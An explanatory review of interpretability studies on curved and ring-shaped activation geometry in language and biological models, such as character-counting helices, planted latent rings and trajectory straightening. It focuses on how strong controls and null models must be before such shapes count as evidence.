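They first searched for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the last token, they could swap the first two between prompts with over 95% success until layer 18. After that layer's processing, these swaps largely failed and swapping the answer began to work, so the model combines the inputs there. Circular probes found the starting month's circle at its own token throughout the model. At the last token, the probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

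Patching between calendar questions and plain sums gave stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The patch worked about as often as the unmodified model answers such questions correctly. Inserting the activation for "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14. In over 60% of such patches, the model output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100.

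The patched sums also distinguished 9 from 21, which a position on a twelve-month circle could not do, because both numbers correspond to September. Circles do play a part in the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles on plain sums and used the probes to change the answers to calendar questions. They had to amplify the signals tenfold, which suggests that these circles may not control the answer alone.

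This result is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting month at its own token in early layers. If October replaces August there, the model can start from 10 instead of 8 and add as usual. The circle of months then supplies an input to the addition but is not the mechanism that performs it. However, the two teams tested different models, so Mistral 7B may calculate differently.

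## A curve that counts characters, tested by intervention

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. Unlike Llama's calendar sums, this calculation works by moving a curve.

Haiku receives tokens without any marking of their length. To break a line correctly, it has to work out how many characters the line already holds, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. One prompt had lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line stopped at 42, after "also called". The next word, "aluminum", does not fit because it needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Haiku gave the newline token a probability of 0.79.

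### From 150 averages to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with the years, the high R² does not show that the counts lie along a straight line.

They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisted curve resembling a helix. Averaging removes most of the differences between texts, so the 95% refers to variance between counts, not variance in the residual stream as a whole.

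A method related to sparse autoencoders had found ten directions, called features, that are each active over a range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features gave nearly the same curve, so the curve does not depend on PCA alone.

### Attention heads that twist the curve

At newline tokens, Haiku represents the line width on a second curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, can compare the line width with the character count. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how strongly it attends to the earlier token.

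Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count's direction and a width's direction peaked at about 0.25, when the count and width were equal. After they multiplied the directions by the matrices of one "boundary head", the cosine reached almost 1, and the best match for each count was a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

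A straight line could not support this comparison. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not peak when they were close. A curve made of waves can slide along itself. Suppose count i lies at

(cos ωi, sin ωi, cos 2ωi, sin 2ωi)

A matrix can move every count i to i + ε by rotating the first pair of coordinates by ωε and the second by 2ωε.

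Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two counts. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same geometric pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when it had to write a sentence of fixed length ending in a given word.

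### Why the curve ripples

The averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the cosine between their averages becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillations that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

They explained it with counts arranged in a ring. For the counts to stay distinguishable, their similarity should fall sharply with distance. As with the eight sensors, the similarity matrix is circulant, so its components are waves. A sharp peak in similarity requires many frequencies, but a few dimensions can represent only the strongest, which here are the lowest.

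In five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If the peak is so narrow that their eigenvalues are nearly equal, the similarity at angle θ around the ring is proportional to

1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ

Dividing by 5, the value at θ = 0, gives the cosine between two counts. The cosine falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. The intended similarity was close to zero at all these distances.

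Ringing can also arise without a network. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve.

### Design or by-product?

Gurnee and colleagues call the ripples optimal because they result from the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinct. This may explain why training favours such a curve. But ripples are expected whenever similarity is sharply peaked and rank is low, whatever caused those two properties. If this explanation is right, there should be more ringing where the peak is sharper, and both did increase from layer 0 to layer 3. The analysts' PCA did not create the ripples, since they also appear in the probes and features.

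Gurnee and colleagues also tested how well sine waves describe the curve. Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. They attributed the gap to the ranges widening at larger counts. The close match is only weak evidence that the model has a special wave-based design, because PCA produces waves from any evenly smooth curve, including the curves that word statistics produce for months and years.

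They pointed out that a linear map can slide Haiku's curve along itself, which is generally not true of the curves in their simulation. This also has a simple explanation. If the dot products between counts depend only on the difference between the counts, shifting every count by one leaves them unchanged, so some rotation must produce the shift. The boundary heads are harder to explain away, because similarity among the counts does not determine the heads' matrices, yet these matrices align the two curves at a useful offset. Rotating the count curve at random many times and passing each copy through the boundary head would be a stronger control than using one random head.

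### One turn in 150 characters

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on openly available models, using text with 150-character lines. It measured each count's angle in the plane of the first two components and fitted a constant rate of turning. A full turn took 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B, 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 in GPT-2. T-Tech noted that the period of about 155 characters in the stronger models matches the line length.

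The line length may well have produced the period. The same fit to a 150-step random walk in many dimensions gives a period of about 184, and a constant rate of turning explains about 98% of the variance in the angle. If similarity instead decays exponentially within a small part of the line, the period approaches 150. The periods of all four models lie between these values, so neither the period nor the steady turning is evidence of a clock-like mechanism.

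This null does not explain the shape of the third component. In the null, that component changes direction at least twice, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that it rises almost steadily in Llama-3.1-8B. They also extended the lines to 300 characters and projected the activations onto directions fitted on the shorter lines. A real 155-character cycle would have produced a second loop, but the curve did not make one. Repeating the PCA on the longer lines would be a further check, because the period should roughly double if the line length sets it.

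### Removing and editing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the leading principal components of the count averages in one early layer. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a newline. As a baseline, they ablated a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

They also edited the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining characters also changed the prediction.

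Todd and colleagues ablated the first three components at layer 5 of Llama. They measured error as how many characters the first predicted break was from the line width. For lines of 150 characters, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5, while ablating a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

A random subspace is an easy baseline to beat. Three random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions contain on average only 0.07% of an activation's squared length, so removing them should do almost nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its control, which matched the number of dimensions removed but not the share of the activation. A fairer control would remove as large a share as the persona subspace does.

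One random draw can also mislead. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B raised the score from 4% to 36%. Ablating eight more random sets gave scores from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%.

The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence in Haiku's case, because general damage would have affected both. The edits also show that the subspace carries the count. But they would work as long as each count had its own average, even if the 150 averages lay in random positions, so they are not evidence that the averages form a curve or that the curve is rippled.

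Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. This links the curve's development to its use, although early ablation would also do little damage if the subspace carried little activity at that stage.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the mechanism by changing the input. Some of Haiku's counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". Inserting this marker into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line length, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction. They then inserted 180 different two-character sequences. Newline usually remained the top prediction, and most of the sequences that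 strongly disrupted it were related to code or delimiters. These 180 insertions give a baseline for judging the effect of "@@".

### Training a model towards a helix

Todd and colleagues, at Goodfire, asked whether a better helix would make Llama-3.1-8B count better. They trained small additions to the weights of layers 0 to 5 to move the average layer 5 activations for each count towards chosen targets. This training did not reward correct line breaks. The main target was one turn of an ideal helix, placed in the directions of three linear probes that predicted the cosine of the count's angle, its sine, and the count itself.

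The table gives the average error on lines of up to 300 characters. Training used lines of 20 to 150 characters.

| Training target | Directions | Error, characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | three probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself | count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | two angle probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | count probe | 8.4 |
| Original averages, spread out | three probes | 9.0 |
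| Original averages, spread out | first three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | first three principal components | 13.2 |
| Correct next token (ordinary fine-tuning) | – | 4.6 |

The helix reduced the error by 2.9 characters in random directions, almost half of the 6.2-character reduction in the probe directions. Part of the benefit therefore does not depend on where Llama represents the count. This is probably because every target in the table requires the correct count for each token, so training towards any of them can make the early layers count more accurately. The improvement can then spread to directions that later layers use.

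The other 3.3 characters show that the choice of directions matters, but they are not evidence for the helix, because both runs used the same shape. Judging the shape requires comparing different targets in suitable directions. Training the count probe to output the plain count achieved 90% of the helix's improvement, which leaves 0.6 characters attributable to the helix.

The difference of 0.6 is larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. But most alternatives used settings chosen for the helix. Spreading the original averages further apart along the principal components reduced their error from 9.6 to 7.8, so better settings alone can produce a larger difference.

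Ablating the principal components did great damage, yet training an ideal helix in them hardly helped. The helix worked best in the three probe directions, although ablating those had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. Probes tend to find directions in which the count stands out from other variation, while PCA finds those in which the averages differ most. The two methods can therefore select different subspaces, and an ablation in one is not evidence about a helix in the other.

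Todd and colleagues also copied the improved activations back into the original model, but only along the three probe directions. This reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9, while copying the whole layer 5 activation reduced it to 7.3. Most of the benefit therefore lay outside the helix they had trained, which fits the idea that the training improved counting more generally.

Their parallel experiment on calendar questions gives stronger evidence for its target shape. Training Llama towards ideal circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 20 numbers raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Circles in random planes reduced it to 28.4%, and assigning the numbers to the wrong points on the correct circles reduced it to 10.2%. Spreading out the model's original averages in the same planes gave 61.9%. Shuffling the character helix in the same way would show how much the order of its points matters.

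### Testing use and testing shape

The ablations and edits show that activity in the count subspace affects where the model breaks a line. A surrogate test on recorded activations cannot show this because it doesn't change what the network computes. The recorded curve could differ from every surrogate and still have no effect on the output.

A surrogate test can show that ringing or a 155-character period needs no special mechanism. Removing a by-product that later layers use does as much damage as removing a structure that training favoured for its shape, so ablation cannot show this.

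Researchers can combine the two methods by putting surrogate curves into the network. They could train Llama towards many smooth curves that keep the counts in order and separate neighbouring counts as well as the helix does. If all the curves used the same directions and were tuned with equal care, a consistent advantage for the helix would be evidence that its shape matters.

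## Memory of earlier text that draws a ring: a planted variable in a small transformer

The character-count curve is built from average activations on running text, in which each count follows slightly smaller ones. Activations carry information about earlier tokens, so the average for a count of 50 may contain traces of the 44 or 47 that came before it. Such traces alone would make the averages for neighbouring counts similar. Gurnee and colleagues had other evidence, from edits and attention heads, but many claims about shape rely only on averages.

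### How long activations stay similar

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the autocorrelation of activations in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They took 500 samples of text, subtracted the average activation at each position and scaled the rest to an average squared length of 1. If φ_t is the scaled activation at token t and T is the last token, the autocorrelation of a layer at lag τ is

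c(τ) = average of φ_T · φ_{T−τ} over the samples

In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation fell close to zero within a few tokens. Deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation at every lag, and in the deepest ones it reached a plateau that spanned the whole sample.

To find out where the plateau came from, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the recorded activations within each sample in Gemma 2 2B. The curves became flat, but they did not drop to zero. If m is the mean activation of a sample and δ_t is what remains at token t after subtracting m, the average dot product of two different positions, over all possible shuffles, is

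|m|² − (average of |δ_t|²)/(T − 1)

The second term was below 0.01, so almost all that remained was |m|². Subtracting each sample's own mean removed the plateau. Shuffling within a sample therefore destroys the decay with distance but keeps whatever is common to the whole text.

They also measured how many consecutive tokens a sparse autoencoder feature stays active for. For the 1,000 most active features in each layer, the average rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. With tokens shuffled within each sample, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus also removed the differences between texts. The average then no longer grew with depth and matched 1/(1 − f), the expected value for a feature that is active on a fraction f of tokens, regardless of whether it was active on earlier ones.

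In an untrained five-layer transformer, Cagnetta and Acevedo found a positive autocorrelation that was the same at every lag within a layer, with values from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Untrained attention roughly averages over all earlier tokens, and any two positions share many of those tokens. They then trained the network on artificial sentences generated by a tree of hidden variables, each of which governs 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. After training, the constant part disappeared, and the autocorrelation in deep layers fell in steps at the distances where a hidden variable stops governing both tokens.

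Neighbouring tokens are therefore not independent samples. Suppose the autocorrelation is c at every lag and an analyst averages n tokens from one text. The expected squared length of the average is

c + (1 − c)/n

If tokens from the same text have pairwise correlation c, the variance of an average over n of them is c + (1 − c)/n times the variance of a single token, compared with 1/n for independent tokens. If c is 0.1, then 1,000 tokens give a ratio of 0.101, which is about what ten independent tokens would give. Adding tokens from the same text cannot bring the ratio below 0.1, but adding other texts can. A permutation test that shuffles labels among single tokens treats them as independent, so it can make chance differences between averages look significant.

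### A hidden variable that walks round a ring

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, described an experiment in which autocorrelation produced a shape as well as false confidence. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, generated the text. Jerpelea chose eight nearly perpendicular directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the teacher's middle layers. These directions did not become active together in ordinary text. At each token, Jerpelea added one of the eight to the teacher's residual stream, which slightly changed its choice of words. The hidden state is the direction being added.

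The state followed a Markov chain, so the next state depended only on the current one. It stayed the same with probability 0.95 and moved to each of its two neighbours on a ring with probability 0.025, so each state lasted 1/0.05 = 20 tokens on average. The arrangement of states on the ring was unrelated to what the directions meant. At every token, the teacher reprocessed the text without the earlier additions, so past states could influence the next word only through words already in the text.

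A student transformer with 110 million parameters learned to predict the next token from 400,000 such texts of 256 tokens each. It never saw the states. Jerpelea trained two other students for comparison:

- The unsteered student learned from text that the teacher wrote without any added directions.
- The uniform-jump student learned from text with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying, but each switch led to any of the other seven states with equal probability.

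To judge how well a student could possibly track the state, Jerpelea computed the beliefs of an ideal observer who knows the teacher and the chain. After token x_t, the observer's probability for state j is

b_t(j) ∝ P_j(x_t) · Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) T_ij

where T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P_j(x_t) is the probability that the teacher writes x_t in state j. The observer's best guess was right for 76% of tokens. A linear readout from the ring student's activations was right for 58%, and one from the uniform-jump student for 52%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Before the first switch in a text, the two students did equally well.

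### The ring that memory draws

Jerpelea then averaged the ring student's activations over all tokens written in each state. In layers 9 to 11 of 12, a PCA plot of the eight centroids showed a ring with every state in its right place. The unsteered student's centroids showed no such ring.

Jerpelea calls this result "a trap". Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces pull each centroid towards the centroids on either side.

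A small calculation shows how little memory this takes. Suppose the student represents the states by eight perpendicular vectors v_1 to v_8 of equal length, so that no two states are more alike than any others. If a little of the previous state remains after each switch, the centroid of state i is

μ_i = v_i + ε(v_{i−1} + v_{i+1})

As with the eight sensors on a ring, the principal components are sines and cosines, and the waves with k cycles have a variance proportional to

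(1 + 2ε cos(2πk/8))²

If ε is positive, the pair with one cycle comes first and traces a ring in the right order. Without memory, all the variances are equal and this pair explains 2/7 (28.6%) of the total. With ε = 0.1, it explains 38.8%. Real state vectors differ in length and are not exactly perpendicular, so a visible ring would usually need more memory than this.

The unsteered student is a poor control for memory because it hardly represents the states and so has little to carry over from one to the next. The uniform-jump student does track the states. If it were run on the ring texts, its activations would also contain traces of a neighbouring state after each switch, and any ring in its centroids would show the size of memory's contribution.

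Jerpelea removed the memory another way, by recomputing the centroids from only the tokens before the first switch in each text. The ring disappeared from the PCA plot. Removing the memory is the likely reason, but the restriction also discards over 90% of the tokens, which makes the centroids noisier, and keeps only the beginnings of texts, where a student has few tokens from which to infer the state. A comparison with equally many tokens from the same positions, in texts that had already switched, would isolate the effect of memory.

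### Ranking the true order among 2,520

A ring can exist in the data without being the largest source of variance. Jerpelea therefore searched for one directly in the centroids from before the first switch, by finding the two vectors u and w that gave the best fit to

μ_i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + w sin(2πi/8)

after centring. At layer 11, this circle explained 38% of the variance among the centroids. Some of that is inevitable. Eight centred points can vary in seven independent ways, of which the cosine and sine cover two, so the average over all possible orders is exactly 2/7, or 28.6%. The true order beat that average by about nine percentage points.

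To find out whether nine points is unusual, Jerpelea refitted the circle with the states in every other order. There are n! ways to assign n items to n places on a circle. Rotating an arrangement (n ways) or reversing its direction (2 ways) does not change the fit, so the number of distinct orders is

n!/(2n) = (n − 1)!/2

The smallest possible p-value is one divided by this number.

| Items | Distinct orders | Smallest p-value | Average fit over all orders |
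|---|---|---|---|
| 7, such as weekdays | 360 | 0.0028 | 33.3% |
| 8, as in this experiment | 2,520 | 0.0004 | 28.6% |
| 12, such as months | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 | 18.2% |

With five items there are only 12 orders, so even a perfect ring could not reach a p-value of 0.05.

For the ring student, the true order ranked first among the 2,520 orders, which gives p = 0.0004. The list is complete and includes the true order, so the p-value has no sampling error. Even if layer 11 had been chosen because it scored best of the 12 layers, the p-value would be about 0.005 after multiplying by 12 to correct for that choice. For the other two students, the true order fell in the middle of the distribution.

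The unsteered student's result makes it unlikely that the eight directions already formed this ring in the teacher's ordinary text. The uniform-jump student is the more informative control because its training text differed only in the pattern of switches between directions. The same directions appeared for equally long stretches, and tracking them was just as useful. Learning to recognise the states is therefore not enough to put them in order, and the order most likely comes from which state followed which in the training text.

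It is less clear what the student has arranged in a ring. Jerpelea distinguishes a network's beliefs about the state from its representation of the states, and takes the centroids as evidence about the representation. But beliefs can also produce a ring of centroids. Even before the first switch, an ideal observer doesn't know whether a switch has happened. After several tokens that suggest state 3, it must allow for a recent move to 2 or 4, so it tends to give those neighbours more probability than distant states.

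Suppose the student's activations are a sum of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length, each weighted by the probability of its state. If the average weights are 0.5 for the true state, 0.1 for each neighbour and 0.06 for each of the other five, a circle explains 38% of the variance among the centroids, even though the eight vectors are all equally far apart. These weights are invented, but the example shows that tracking the state might be enough to produce the measured ring. Repeating the test on tokens where the ideal observer is nearly certain would help distinguish the two explanations.

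Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring, so the experiment provides no evidence that the student uses it. The study also covered only one ring, one teacher and one set of directions.

### Straighter paths through a sentence

Autocorrelation matters just as much for claims about the path activations follow from token to token. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that language models straighten this path so that they can predict what comes next by extending it in a straight line. If x_k is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between v_k and v_{k+1}. The average angle over 8,408 sentences fell from the first layer to the middle layers in GPT2-XL, but showed no systematic change in an untrained copy.

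The untrained copy shows that the architecture alone does not straighten the paths. It cannot show whether training makes paths straight or only makes neighbouring activations more alike, which also reduces the angle. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2, the average dot product of successive steps, divided by their average squared length, is

(2ρ₁ − ρ₂ − 1)/(2 − 2ρ₁)

In many dimensions, this is close to the cosine of a typical angle. For independent activations it is −0.5, or 120 degrees, so a path with no memory doubles back on itself. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially, the angle falls to about 104 degrees at ρ₁ = 0.5 and approaches 90 degrees, the value for a random walk, as ρ₁ approaches 1.

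A component shared by the whole text cancels out of every step, so it doesn't change the angle. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the rest of the autocorrelation, summed over all lags, grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off. This fits the finding that paths are straightest in the middle layers. They also describe curvature as a local form of autocorrelation, so the straightening may be an expected by-product of growing similarity between neighbouring tokens.

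The size of the angle also matters for the proposed function. If steps are equally long, repeating the last step predicts the next activation better than assuming no change only when the angle between consecutive steps is below 60 degrees. An angle that starts near 120 degrees would have to fall by half to reach that threshold. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that direction barely persists from one word to the next at what it calls the predictive layer, and concludes that the model does not use the trajectory for its own processing.

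In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B 600 passages and, as a baseline, the same passages with their tokens in random order. In layers 15 to 25, the activation paths became much straighter for the normal passages and less so for the shuffled ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo had shuffled activations after recording them, whereas this shuffle changes the network's input. It removes everything that depends on coherent text, including the usual similarity between neighbouring activations. The comparison therefore shows that straightening depends on word order, but it does not show that the paths are straighter than their autocorrelation alone would make them.

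Shuffling recorded paths has limits too. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, from the path of their activations. Classifiers trained on paths in scrambled order reached only about 56% accuracy on new sentences. The original classifier must therefore have used order, but order includes autocorrelation as well as the jagged stretches that the study was designed to detect. The paper acknowledges that it did not definitively show that the classifier relied on jaggedness.

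Hosseini and colleagues obtained more specific evidence from random walks on a 6 × 6 grid with an unrelated word at each point. Short test walks followed straighter paths late in a 1,024-token context than early in it. Straightening increased with the model's preference for words the grid allowed next, with a correlation of 0.87 across five context lengths. Any two quantities that grow with context would correlate strongly over five points, so a long context of the same words in random order would be a useful control.

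In prompts made of example questions and answers, adding examples straightened the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer. In the task of naming a country's capital, it did not straighten the path through the answers, even though the analysis included only prompts that the model answered correctly. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that straightening accompanies the continuous prediction of a sequence but is not a general sign of learning from context.

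King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether curvature affects a model's predictions. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, higher curvature was associated with greater uncertainty about the next token, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15 (2% of the variance). When they nudged single activations in the middle layers along the path's own steps, the uncertainty changed in line with the change in curvature. Equally large nudges in random directions, or along the leading principal components of the activations, had no such effect.

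These baselines are much stronger than a random subspace alone. The principal components control for directions in which activations vary a lot, and King and colleagues also reweighted the nudges so that each kind changed the curvature by similar amounts. One remaining alternative explanation is that the nudge changes how much earlier text an activation reflects as well as the angle, because moving the activation along its latest step also moves it towards or away from the previous token's activation.

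### Longer reasoning and less direct paths

Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have asked whether the path of activations changes when a problem is harder. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measured directness, the distance between a path's start and end divided by the path's length, which is 1 for a straight line. In a random walk in many dimensions, squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, so directness after n equal steps is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Models write more on harder problems, so their paths would become less direct even if nothing else changed.

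Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with related models that had no reasoning training, on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic. For the reasoning models, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in programming was −0.73. To correct for text length, they fitted directness to the logarithm of length and correlated difficulty with the residuals, which changed the correlation to +0.41. The table gives the median correlations after this correction.

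| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic (Boolean satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only in programming. In logic, both follow more direct paths on harder problems once length is taken into account, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

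The fit could leave some effect of length behind, because directness in a random walk is not a linear function of the logarithm of length. Gjølbye and colleagues found little remaining dependence on length and tried three other corrections. The difference in programming remained under all three, but its size varied with the correction.

Surrogate paths could replace the fitted curve, but not if they are made by shuffling the steps of the real paths. Shuffling preserves a path's length and endpoint, so every surrogate would have exactly the same directness as the original. A useful null would generate paths of the same length as the real ones, with steps whose sizes and correlations do not depend on difficulty.

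### Paths from layer to layer

Within a given model, the paths that single tokens' vectors follow through the layers all have the same number of steps, so length is less of a problem, but the choice of null still matters. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that these paths turned by an average of 0.78 radians for reasoning prompts in GPT-2, but only 0.31 for prompts that varied the wording. With random embeddings, the differences between kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05. This control supports the paper's view that the effect comes from trained weights. It is weaker support for the claim that curvature tracks how much computation a task needs, because reasoning prompts also contain different words. Prompts with nearly the same words but different reasoning demands would test that claim more directly.

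*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared each word's path through the layers with 1,000 synthetic paths built from random unit vectors. In BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, the real paths were about 10.1 times as long as the straight line between their ends, and the synthetic ones 4.7 times. The synthetic value is close to √24, or 4.9, as expected for a random walk. If the steps were all perpendicular, the ratio could not exceed √24 whatever their sizes, so later steps in the real paths must partly undo earlier ones. The paper presents the difference as evidence that embedding space is curved. But BERT rescales each vector after every layer, which limits how far a path can get from its start and could produce much of this reversal. A stricter null would rescale the synthetic paths in the same way after each step.

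## When the verdict depends on the null: biological models and random networks

A shape can pass one test and fail another because each null model keeps different features of the data. Kendiukhov (2026) documented this in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* by testing 141 hypotheses about two networks against increasingly strict nulls.

### A screen of 141 hypotheses

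The two networks, scGPT and Geneformer, were trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and they process genes much as a language model processes words. Kendiukhov ran cells from lung and immune tissue through scGPT and averaged each gene's residual stream vectors over the cells, which gave one vector per gene in each of the 12 layers. Kendiukhov held out a second lung dataset while tuning the analysis and used Geneformer for comparisons between the models.

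An AI agent did the screening. One part of it wrote and ran the experiments, while another read the results and proposed the next hypotheses. Over 52 rounds, it tested, for example, whether genes form loops or clusters in the model and whether the geometry can identify regulatory pairs, in which one gene controls the activity of another. The main statistic for these pairs was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen regulatory pair scores higher than a randomly chosen other pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. Kendiukhov reported gains over a baseline.

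| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each coordinate | How the coordinates vary together |
| Label permutation | All vectors and the number of regulatory pairs | Which pairs are regulatory |
| Rewiring | How many neighbours each gene has | Which genes are neighbours |
| Coexpression matching | The link between regulation and genes being active in the same cells | Any further link between regulation and geometry |

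The strictest control, the "max-null audit", required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null. About 40 of the 141 hypotheses gave results in the expected direction, about 27 of those exceeded their main null, and fewer than 15 passed the audit.

The size of an effect poorly predicted whether it would exceed strict nulls. One measure of curvature raised the AUROC by 0.079 on average and improved it in all 24 comparisons, but did not exceed strict nulls in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split. The best-supported feature raised the AUROC only slightly more, by 0.094, and exceeded its nulls in every group. This feature combined clusters in scGPT with a database of which genes activate or repress others, so it does not measure the model's geometry alone.

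The coexpression null plays the role that word counts play for language models. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other. A distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes raised the AUROC by 0.017. Against the coexpression null, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

### Loops that pass one null and fail another

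Persistent homology detects loops by linking all points that are closer together than some distance, then gradually increasing that distance. Points on a ring first join into a loop, and later links fill in its middle. The loop's lifetime is the difference between the distances at which it forms and is filled in. Kendiukhov reduced the vectors of 350 genes to 20 principal components, then added up the lifetimes of all loops among the resulting points.

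scGPT had significantly more loop structure than the feature shuffle in 11 of 12 layers for the first lung dataset and in all 12 layers for each of the other two. The strongest lung layer had a reported p-value of 0.006, but a single test with 20 surrogates cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. The reported value may come from combining the p-values for the three random samples of genes by Fisher's method, which gives 0.0056 if the data had more loop structure than all 20 surrogates in each sample. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, and these three used the same model.

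When Kendiukhov used rewiring instead, none of 24 tests was significant. The loops therefore cannot pass an audit that includes rewiring either.

The feature shuffle is an easy null to reject. It turns clusters of related genes into one diffuse cloud, which changes the distances between points and therefore the lifetimes of loops. Surrogates that keep the covariances, such as those from tensor maximum entropy, would be a fairer comparison.

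The rewiring null is hard to reject for a different reason. Rewiring starts from a graph that links each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12, and swaps the links at random. A connected graph with n points and m links has m − n + 1 independent cycles. For 350 genes with 12 neighbours each, m is at least 2,100, so there are at least 1,751 cycles. Rewiring does not change this number as long as the graph stays connected. In the real graph, two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, so triangles fill in many of the cycles. After rewiring, only a few percent of such pairs are linked, so more loops stay open. A test against these surrogates might therefore fail to detect a ring even when the genes lie on a perfect one.

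The rewiring test does not support the conclusion Kendiukhov drew from it, that the loops arise from the specific pattern of which genes are neighbours. Rewiring destroys this pattern, so if the loops depended on it, the real data should have scored higher than the surrogates. Together, the two results show that scGPT's genes form more loops than unrelated coordinates would, but not detectably more than a random graph with the same number of links per gene.

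### Seven false positives in 141 tests

If all 141 nulls were true and the tests were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would give about 7 false positives on average (141 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one would be 99.9% (1 − 0.95¹⁴¹). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain all 27 results that beat their main null, but several of them could be false. The actual number is hard to estimate because requiring a result to hold in several tissues makes false positives rarer, while trying many layers and settings makes them more common.

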